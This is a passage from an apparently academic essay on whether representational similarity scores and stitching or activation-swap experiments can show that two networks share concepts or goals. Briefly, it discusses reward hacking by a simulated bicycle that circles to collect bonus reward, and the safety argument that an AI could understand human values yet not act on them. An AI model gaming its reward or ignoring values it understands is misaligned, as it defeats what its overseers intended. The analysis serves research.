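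A requirement that allows for human variation would have to distinguish what people agree on from what they don't. A model would share the concept of a seal to the extent that it agreed with people about the uncontested facts, disagreed only where people disagree with each other, and applied the concept to roughly the same animals. Similarity judgements can test part of this if the questions include the uncontested facts, but they cannot test whether the model uses the same internal state when it recognises a seal, answers a question about seals and decides what to do about one.

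## Experiments that test similarity scores against behaviour

To find out whether a shared internal state affects behaviour, researchers have to change the networks and observe the effect. Some experiments alter networks in known ways and check whether similarity scores reflect the changes. Others join parts of two networks, or move activations from one network into another, and check how the resulting system behaves.

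### Deleting information from a layer

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a similarity index's score to change when a network loses an ability and to stay the same when nothing important has changed.

To test the first requirement, Ding and colleagues used BERT, a language model with 768 units in each layer. They found the principal components of its last layer, which are directions in activation space ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted them one at a time, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell from the remaining activations whether a sentence about a film was positive. Its accuracy was 80 percent with the full layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For each similarity index, they recorded the point at which the damaged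 layer scored as more different from the original than a second BERT trained from different random initial weights did.

| Index | Components deleted by then | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA builds on correlations that no invertible linear map can change. It did best here but failed the second requirement. When two BERTs differed only in their starting weights, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

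CKA misses so much because it gives large components far more weight than small ones. Suppose a layer has four components with strengths (singular values) of 10, 3, 3 and 3. The three weak ones carry 21 percent of the variation, but if all three are deleted, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is still 0.99. The Procrustes distance, after scaling both layers to size 1, is 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

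Ding and colleagues then correlated the indices with differences in ability across many networks. For language models, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.91 when the networks differed in large ways, such as which layer the activations came from or how many components were missing. They were much lower when the networks differed only in the random choices made during training. No index had a correlation as high as 0.25 with accuracy on two unusual tests, one about antonyms and one about numbers. A high score is therefore better evidence against a large difference in ability than against a small one, even if the small one affects how a model handles unfamiliar cases.

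### Changing the score but not the behaviour

CKA can also change a great deal while a network's behaviour stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple change. Take a layer's activation vectors for a set of inputs, leave a share ρ of them where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the old layer and the new one approaches

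ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

where m is the average of the vectors that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original vectors after centring, and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. If half the vectors move, ‖m‖² is a tenth of E‖x‖² and D is 9, CKA falls to 0.3.

Shifting one layer's activation vectors has no effect on the next layer if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They moved one group of activation vectors without any crossing a class boundary. The similarity score CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could sort both the old and the new vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving just one of tens of thousands of vectors far enough had a similar effect.

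They also retrained a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The scores compared every pair of layers in the network, so they formed a grid that could be shown as an image.

| Target of the retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
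| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |
| A grid that looks like a Christmas tree, goblin, carrot, bow and arrow, or sword | 85.3–85.7% |

Braun and colleagues showed that networks can keep their function while their geometry changes. Here the retraining produced such changes by itself, partly by pushing some members of one class far away from everything else. Ordinary training does not aim for such changes, and Davari and colleagues say the problem may never arise in many applications. They advise caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models.

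### Easy features crowd out hard ones

Similarity scores can also be misleading for networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), small networks received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features of them. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and used both in the same way, each for one output. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variation in activity and the hard one only about 5 percent.

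Distances in that layer therefore mostly reflect the easy feature. The squared distance between two inputs is about ten times as large when they differ only in the easy feature as when they differ only in the hard one.

Part of the cause is that networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other part is that there are several ways to compute a hard feature. Take exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could compute it with a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "not both", and another with a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second":

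| Inputs | First network | Second network | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | yes |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | yes |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | no |

Both networks answer every case correctly, yet the RSA score between these layers is −0.79. The first network gives the two "yes" cases the same vector and the "no" cases different vectors, while the second does the reverse.

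*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses RSA to compare networks that computed an easy feature, a hard feature, or both. Networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features even resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on several easy features.

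This is a problem for judging a model by whether it falls within the variation between individuals. If the hard-feature networks were people, a model that could do none of their tasks would match them better than they matched each other. Feather and colleagues' test would still reject the model, because it also requires the model's behaviour to match, but a researcher who compared only the internals would wrongly accept it.

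### Choosing an index

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs 24 similarity indices through the same six tests on networks for images, text and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite each other). Two tests check whether scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check whether an index can distinguish networks trained with different labels, different misleading cues or different amounts of altered data, and whether it scores neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

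No index was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard score, which is related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, ranked first for images.

The test with misleading cues is closest to a question about concepts. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial cue to the training data that gave away the right label always, sometimes or never. Networks that had learned to rely on the cue to the same degree should resemble one another most. The table shows how well four indices separated these groups in one example from each field, where 1 is perfect:

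| Index | Graphs | Language (BERT) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard score | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

An index can therefore be reliable at identifying which cue an image network uses but poor at doing the same for a language model. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing an index to suit the task. To find out whether two models share a concept, a researcher would first have to show that the index can detect the difference in models whose cues are known.

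### Stitching two networks together

Stitching avoids the choice of index by asking whether one network can use another's activations. It works as follows:

1. Cut two trained networks, A and B, at a chosen layer.
2. Connect the first part of A, the sender, to the last part of B, the receiver, through a small new layer called the stitch. In image networks, the stitch usually applies one linear map at every position in the image.
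3. Freeze A and B, and train only the stitch.
4. Test the combined network on new inputs and compare its accuracy with that of B.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak popularised it in 2021 as a way of comparing representations. They found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. Because the stitch is too simple to solve the task alone, they took success to mean that the two networks had similar representations. They proposed that all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations.

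Later experiments cast doubt on this reading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image networks at every combination of layers. A late layer of the sender worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver, even a distant one. Controls with untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitch was not powerful enough to solve the task by itself. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the stitch might produce unusual activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answer, but their test of this was inconclusive.

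Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for that explanation. They stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network. Every layer should be most similar to itself, but stitching gave this result for only 64 percent of layers in one type of image network and 24 percent in another. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance gave the correct result every time. They attribute the failure of stitching to the fact that the stitch is trained to produce right answers, so it can produce activations unlike any that the receiver normally has.

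They prefer direct matching, which fits the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same inputs and ignores the labels. Direct matching always picked out the right layer within a network. Between separately trained networks of the first type, it found the corresponding layer 92.5 percent of the time when they judged it by how closely the activations matched, and 66 percent when they judged it by the combined network's accuracy.

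### Birdsong, colours and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether networks must use similar information to be stitched. They began with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, training one network to recognise the digit and ignore the colour, and another to do the reverse. They trained the stitch on pictures where each digit always had its own colour. The digit network could then use the colour network's activations at every layer, and it was more accurate with them than on its own.

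The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, then tested the combined network only on colour patches. The receiver had learned to distinguish a 3 from an 8, but in the combined network it distinguished red from green with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent on its own digits.

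Next, they removed the sender altogether. They chose ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these to the digit network through a stitch. This also succeeded. They tried harder cases with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Source of the activations | Receiver | Best accuracy | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, shown ten classes of photographs | birdsong network | 88.4% | 78.0% |
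| Clusters of random noise | ImageNet network | 100% | 76.1% |
| Network trained on pictures with altered textures | ImageNet network | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The last row shows that stitching can fail. Early layers were also harder to stitch than late ones. Accuracy with the noise was only about 5 percent in the first two positions, but at least 96 percent in the other four.

Smith and colleagues argue that stitching mainly needs activations that form separate clusters. Suppose that a layer has 512 units and its activations form ten tight clusters. The ten cluster averages are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points that the receiver classifies as the digits 0 to 9. Such a map exists whether the clusters came from digits, birdsong or random noise. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell.

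In another experiment, they stitched a digit-classifying network to itself and trained the stitch to give every digit the next digit's label. This also worked, especially in late layers, so the stitch could turn the network's state for a 7 into one that the remaining layers labelled 8. A stitch can therefore succeed while pairing clusters that represent different digits, so its success doesn't show that the paired states have the same content.

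In the first experiment by Smith and colleagues, which follows the original procedure of Bansal and colleagues, a network that uses colour scored as fully compatible with one that uses shape. Most of these experiments depart from that procedure by training the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and a defender of stitching could object to it, but the objection doesn't apply to the first experiment. A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations separate the classes and that a simple map can turn them into something the receiver classifies correctly. It therefore shows only that the information needed for the labels can be recovered.

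### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and change the method. They reason that two networks that use the same information should also be unaffected by the same differences between inputs.

For each training photograph, they make an image that looks like noise but produces almost the same activations in the sender at the stitch as the photograph does, much like the model metamers of Feather and colleagues. They then train the stitch on these images, using the receiver's own response to each image as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs.

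Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel and the receiver by shape. The sender classifies a noise image with the right pixel as a cat, but the receiver does not. The stitch therefore learns to turn the sender's cat state into the receiver's response to noise, and fails on real cats. The test works only if the training targets come from the receiver. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the true labels instead, the new images made little difference, because a photograph and its counterpart have the same label.

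They tested the method on four senders, all stitched into the same CIFAR-10 network:

| Sender | Ordinary stitching, late layers | New method |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver itself | high agreement | high agreement |
| Same training, different starting weights | high agreement | some loss |
| Trained first without labels | high agreement | greater loss |
| Trained on photographs with a coloured pixel that gives away the class | high agreement | falls to chance |

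Direct matching did not avoid the problem under ordinary stitching. It too reached high agreement with the pixel network in late layers.

A second experiment used pixel cues that neither network had seen. An ordinary stitch learned to exploit them, but with the new method this effect was much smaller and often close to zero. The method also overturned an earlier finding that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, which have learned to resist tiny changes designed to fool them. Under the new method, robust networks resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary networks.

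Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check these results against, and they studied only image classifiers. The method may also be too strict for some purposes. Two networks could respond to every ordinary photograph of a cat in the same way as each other and still get a low score because they respond differently to images of noise. As with metamers, whether that difference matters depends on which theory of content one accepts.

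### Swapping activations between networks

Stitching replaces everything the receiver would have computed up to that layer. In a more precise experiment, researchers change one thing and predict the result. This kind of experiment can also reveal a feature that explains little of the variation, because it measures the feature's effect rather than its share of the geometry.

In the basic version, a researcher runs two networks on different inputs, then moves part of the first network's activations into the second. Suppose both networks count coloured beads, and network A has seen five red beads while network B has seen three blue ones. If the moved part carries only the count, B should now behave as if it had seen five blue beads. If B also switches to red, the researcher has moved information about colour as well.

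The difficulty is to find the right part, since the count may be spread over many units. Satchel Grant's *Model Alignment Search* (2025) learns an invertible linear map for each network that gathers the information to be exchanged into a few numbers. If Q_A and Q_B are the two maps, and h_A and h_B are the activation vectors, the altered vector for B is

h′ = Q_B⁻¹ [ first k numbers of Q_A h_A, remaining numbers of Q_B h_B ]

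In the bead example, suppose A stores the count as the sum of two units and the colour as their difference, with 1 for red and −1 for blue. A then represents five red beads as (3, 2). Suppose B stores twice the count in its first unit and the colour in its second, so it represents three blue beads as (6, −1). Moving only the count from A to B changes B's vector to (10, −1), which is how B represents five blue beads. Grant used the method to transfer counts between networks that had started from different random weights.

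A successful swap is good evidence that both networks track the count and that B uses the transferred state as it uses its own. It is weaker evidence that A and B use that state in the same way. Every swap between the pet and prey networks works perfectly because their hidden layers are identical, yet their readouts give opposite answers for a deer. A researcher has to run the swap in both directions and compare what each network then does to see whether they use a state in the same way.

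### Carrying a concept from one model to another

Researchers often represent a concept in a large language model as a direction in activation space. They can find this direction by averaging the activations for texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. Adding the direction to the model's activations while it generates text often makes the concept more prominent in the output.

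To test whether a second model has a corresponding direction, researchers train a mapping between the two models' activations on ordinary text, translate the direction, and add the result to the second model. If the mapping is linear, with f(h) = Wh + b, a direction d always becomes Wd, because

f(h + d) − f(h) = Wd

With a nonlinear mapping, the translated direction can depend on the starting point, so it is less clear that a single direction has been transferred. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred directions between models in this way and changed the second model's outputs as predicted, mainly for safety-relevant behaviours.

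This is stronger evidence than a high similarity score, since the translated direction has the effect that researchers predicted before the test. But adding any large vector can change a model's output, so the translated direction has to do better than random directions of the same length. A direction found in the second model itself is also a useful comparison, because it shows how large an effect to expect.

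Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, from experiments of this kind. It takes standard tests of how well a dictionary of features describes and controls one model, and applies them across two models. The translation score measures how well a translated activation vector can replace the second model's own vector, and the concept consistency score measures how well a feature learned in one model functions as the same feature in the other. Methods that used no paired examples failed to match individual inputs on real data, but pairing as little as 1 percent of the data fixed this. A few known links between two systems also helped a great deal in Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations.

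### When the mapping does the work

All these experiments need a mapping, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any of them succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) examines a closely related test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the mapping may take any form, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly, although they could not do the task.

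The pet network shows how this can happen. One absurd account of how it identifies pets is that it counts the letters in an animal's English name and classifies the animal as a pet if the number is divisible by three.

| Animal | Activation vector | Letters | Divisible by three? | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 4) | 3 | yes | yes |
| cat | (2, 4) | 3 | yes | yes |
| rabbit | (4, 3) | 6 | yes | yes |
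| pheasant | (4, 1) | 8 | no | no |
| deer | (5, 1) | 4 | no | no |

Suppose the mapping is a lookup table that pairs each vector with the number of letters in the corresponding word. To test the account, we show the network a deer and change the letter count from 4 to 6. The table converts 6 back into the vector (4, 3), and the network outputs yes, as the account predicts. Every other change to the count also works, even though the network has never been given a word, because the table contains all the information about spelling.

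A linear mapping could not do this. The dog and cat differ only in the first unit and have the same number of letters, so the mapping would have to ignore that unit. It would then give the pheasant and deer equal counts, because they also differ only in the first unit, but they have 8 and 4 letters. The account could also fail on a new animal, such as a hamster, which is not in the table. If the network correctly said yes to a hamster, the account would be wrong, because "hamster" has seven letters.

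A linear mapping can miss a concept that two networks share if one of them stores it in a nonlinear form. A failed test with a linear mapping could therefore mean that the concept is missing or that the mapping was too simple to find it. A failed stitch is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Planning a causal test of a shared concept

Anyone testing whether two language models share the concept DOG can avoid most of these problems by making three decisions before seeing the results.

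The researcher first has to decide how complex the mapping may be. Even a linear mapping can fit any data when there are too few inputs, so the researcher should use many more inputs than the layer has units and try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If the untrained network also passes, the match comes from the mapping's flexibility rather than from anything the network learned. Testing several mappings of increasing complexity would show how much flexibility the match requires.

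The second decision is which inputs to hold back. If the mapping was trained on thousands of sentences about dogs, testing it on new ones is not enough, because it could have learned the link between the two systems' dog states directly. A stricter test leaves dogs out of the mapping's training, as Gideoni and colleagues left out pizza when they connected a vision model to a language model. If the mapping still sends the dog state to the right place, the surrounding concepts must have determined where it belongs. The test should also include cases that separate dogs from whatever usually accompanies them, such as dogs without leads and leads without dogs.

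The third decision is what to predict. The prediction should specify what will change in the output and what will stay the same, because "the output will change" is too weak. Suppose the second model is processing a story about a cat, and the experimenter replaces its cat state with the first model's dog state. The model's output should now describe barking, still call the animal a mammal, and keep the owner's name and the colour of the sofa the same. The predictions about what stays the same are as important as the others because they distinguish a change of concept from general disruption. Both kinds of prediction should cover several uses of the state, such as naming the animal, drawing conclusions about it and answering questions, because a concept is supposed to be reusable.

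Two models that passed such a test in both directions would share more than a geometry, because each would have a state for dogs that the other could use in much the same inferences. They could still act differently towards dogs.

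## Why matching geometry leaves goals undetermined

Suppose a guard robot aims to keep dogs off a lawn, and a host robot has the opposite goal. Whether a similarity score could reveal the difference depends on what counts as having the same goal.

### When two goals are the same

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, define exactly when two goals are the same. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step, in which the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. Two reward functions express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order by value.

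The rewards themselves can differ. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, and neither does adding 5 to each, as long as the agent cannot affect how many steps it takes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) adds a less obvious change, called potential-based shaping. A designer gives every situation a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step. Together, these changes are

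R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

When γ is below 1, the formula already covers adding a constant c to every reward, because this is the same as giving every situation the potential c / (γ − 1).

Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (2016) show how other bonuses can go wrong. In the example, a bicycle has to travel along a row of places, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the end. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. The bicycle can then earn more by riding back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, than by finishing. Shaping would also subtract 3 for each move back, so a round trip would earn −2, as it did before the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without penalising it for driving away, and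 it circled its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping can change the best policy in some environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in a single known environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. The scaling factor has to be positive because multiplying every reward by −1 reverses the ranking.

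### A distance between goals

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turned this account into a distance called EPIC. It removes any shaping from the two reward functions and computes the correlation ρ between them over a broad sample of steps:

EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Suppose we instead treated the rewards as a layer with one unit and compared them by linear CKA. With a single unit in each system, the CKA formula reduces to ρ², which discards the sign:

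| Relation between the rewards | ρ | EPIC distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncorrelated | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Exactly opposite goals | −1 | 1 | 1 |

EPIC places opposite goals as far apart as possible, while CKA gives them a perfect similarity score. Skalse and colleagues show that a small EPIC distance does not limit how badly an agent could do by pursuing one reward function instead of the other, and they propose distances that do provide a limit. Their distances also treat a goal and its reverse as different.

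### Reversing a ranking without changing a distance

The same problem arises in layers with many units, because RSA and CKA ignore reflections. Suppose the guard robot represents each of three outcomes with two numbers. The first number is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The rest of the robot treats the second number as the outcome's value. The host robot is identical except that its second number has the opposite sign.

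| Outcome | Guard robot | Host robot |
|---|---|---|
| A: gate open, dog on the lawn | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B: gate closed, dog on the path | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| C: gate open, no dog | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| distance A–B | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| distance A–C | 2 | 2 |
| distance B–C | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| ranking, best first | C, B, A | A, B, C |

Every distance is the same, so RSA and CKA both give 1, yet the robots have opposite goals.

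This works in a layer of any size. Let w be a direction of length 1 such that w · x is the value of the outcome with activation vector x. Reflecting every vector along w gives

x′ = x − 2(w · x)w

w · x′ = w · x − 2(w · x) = −(w · x)

The reflection preserves all distances and reverses all values. An index that ignored rotations but not reflections would have the same problem, because rotating the guard robot's three points by 180 degrees changes the sign of both numbers and again makes the ranking A, B, C.

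The reflection changes the goal only because the host robot's readout still treats high second numbers as good. If the readout also changed sign, the two robots would rank the outcomes alike. The goal therefore depends on both the representation and how the readout uses it, but a similarity score measures only the representation.

### One representation, many goals

Changing the readout alone is a second way to reach the same conclusion. Suppose several robots share the guard robot's representation exactly but weight its two numbers differently:

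| Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | C, A, B |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0 | B, C, A |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −4 | B, A, C |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | A, C, B |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −2 | A, B, C |

These are all six possible rankings. In general, if the activation vectors for a set of outcomes are linearly independent, as they can be in a wide layer, then any ranking of those outcomes can be produced by some choice of weights. Ten such outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and a perfect similarity score is compatible with all of them.

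Harvey and colleagues describe CKA as the average agreement between two systems' best readouts over many tasks. Reversing a task's targets reverses both readouts, so their agreement does not change. A task and its opposite therefore count equally towards the score, and CKA also leaves goals undetermined. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were never meant to show that two systems share a mechanism.

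*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes an agent designed to learn about its environment before it is given any reward. It learns a vector F for each action it could take now and a vector B for each step it might reach later. When someone supplies a reward function r, the agent multiplies each B by the reward at that step and averages the results to get a vector z. It then takes the action whose F has the largest dot product with z. Reversing the reward turns z into −z and leaves B unchanged.

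In the original method, F can also vary with z, so comparing the F vectors might reveal something about the goal. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) remove that dependence by learning both vectors for one fixed policy. Two copies of such an agent could have identical representations but opposite goals, differing only in z. On ten simulated control problems, these agents did 24 percent better on average than agents trained with the original method at pursuing new rewards without further training.

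An experiment with rats suggests that animals can also keep what they have learned about an object while its value to them reverses. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever always appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to retreat from it. The researchers then gave them injections that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the craving began. They still ignored a lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not made every lever attractive.

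The rats could not have learned a new value for the lever, so they must have combined their old knowledge with their new bodily state. However, the study did not measure representational geometry. Activity rose sharply in brain areas involved in motivation, so a comparison of geometry that included those areas might have shown a change, even if a comparison limited to the memory of the lever would not have.

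### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A system can represent someone else's goal accurately and work against it. A chess program that scores positions from White's point of view can play either side, choosing moves that lead to high scores as White and low scores as Black. When it plays Black, it uses White's ranking of positions to predict White's moves and counter them. Similarly, evidence that an AI model represents what people value does not show that the model acts on those values.

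Writers on AI safety illustrate the difference between understanding human values and caring about them with a genie who understands a wish perfectly but grants it only as far as its own goal allows. They argue that a more intelligent AI system would understand human values better without gaining a reason to adopt them. Critics reply that current language models generally do what people mean, and that the genie story assumes a goal that programmers wrote by hand. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that understanding and caring rarely go together. But the evidence that models do what people mean comes from their behaviour, so it does not show that a similarity score could replace observing that behaviour.

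Psychopathy is often cited as a human example. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people without convictions. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but are not motivated by it. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also asked participants whether they would do something, which is not quite the same as asking whether it would be right.

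Later evidence is mixed. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people higher in psychopathy are more likely to choose to harm one person for a greater benefit, but not more likely to judge such acts right, which supports the distinction between knowing and caring. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's standards. The two may therefore be partly linked in people, even though they are separable in principle.

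### Comparing actions and labelled outcomes

A defender of similarity scores could reply that researchers should compare the layers that produce actions. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* mentions a similar proposal, to compare systems by their output functions. This helps only if the comparison keeps track of which unit controls which action. Suppose each robot's last layer has one unit for chasing a visitor and one for opening the gate:

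| Visitor | Guard robot (chase, open) | Host robot (chase, open) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| cat | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| owner | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

Swapping two units is a reflection, so RSA and CKA still give these layers a perfect score. Comparing the layers action by action reveals the difference, but this tests behaviour rather than geometry.

Behaviour is better evidence about goals, but a narrow range of it can also mislead. If one robot ranks the outcomes C, B, A from best to worst and another ranks them C, A, B, both will bring about C whenever they can. They will act differently only when C is out of reach. Gleave and colleagues raise this problem for learned reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function,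 and notes that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. With three outcomes, we could work out each robot's ranking by offering it every pair and seeing which outcome it brings about, provided it knows what its actions will do.

Labelled outcomes can also fix the sign. If researchers already know that the second number represents value, they can infer from a robot's preference for C over A that higher numbers are better. If they don't know which direction represents value, that preference still leaves three of the six rankings possible, so they need more labels.

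The labels must also come from the system's own choices. A researcher could ask people to rate outcomes and then find a direction in a model's activation space that predicts the ratings. This would show that the model represents what people like. The researcher would have to intervene on that direction to show that it influences the model's choices.

### Goals that shape what a system represents

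A stronger reply is that representations depend on goals. A system trained to find a lost terrier has to distinguish breeds, while one trained to keep all dogs off a lawn does not. Zheng and colleagues show that, to represent the best policies for every possible reward exactly, F and B need at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of situation and action. For a grid with 100 squares and four possible moves, that means at least 400 dimensions. With fewer, the errors can be arbitrarily large for some rewards, so a limited system has to serve some goals better than others, and its geometry may contain evidence of which ones.

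This evidence shows more about which differences matter to a system than about which outcomes it favours. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the arrangement of dog, wolf and car that best resists weight noise is a line spaced by the outputs 0, 1 and 7. The spacing would be the same if the outputs were 0, −1 and −7. The guard robot and the host robot both need to notice dogs, so we could not tell which was which from their shared sensitivity to dogs.

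Opposite goals may still produce different internal geometries in practice, because they lead to different experiences. An agent that seeks out dogs will meet more of them than one that avoids them, and may learn finer distinctions among them. Researchers would have to know how each agent gathered its experience to use such a difference as evidence of the agents' goals.

### Shared concepts as a precondition for shared goals

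*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values, which resembles Sucholutsky and Griffiths' claim about representations. If that is right, evidence that two systems share concepts would be relevant to whether they share goals, but would not be enough to show that they do.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), studies how mismatched concepts can make an observer misread someone's goals. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows about the building concludes that she prefers fast food.

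Rane and colleagues simulated such cases in mazes. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. Another algorithm, which accounted for what the traveller might have overlooked, inferred the right one, even though the traveller reached the preferred place in only one of three mazes. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the second algorithm's.

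The simulations support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but lacks a belief about this one, so the experiment shows that inferring someone's goals requires knowing what they believe. The argument about concepts still seems right for goals we have to describe to a machine, but it does not require the machine's geometry to match ours.

Two systems can agree in a limited range of circumstances without sharing concepts. One robot might detect dogs by body heat and another by shape, and both might keep a lawn free of dogs for years. Their rankings would differ if there were a warm lawnmower or a toy dog on the lawn. The wider the range of circumstances in which two systems must agree, the more their concepts have to match.

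## Experiments on shared values and goals in AI models

Matching geometry could help a system learn a goal, even though it does not determine one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* by giving artificial agents different similarity structures and then rewarding them according to people's values.

### Learning what people value

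The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People judged how similar the actions were and rated each one from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty. The researchers also obtained similarities between the same actions from 16 embedding models and four GPT models, and built an agent around each model's table of similarities. Each agent could learn which parts of its table's geometry brought high rewards, but it could not change the table.

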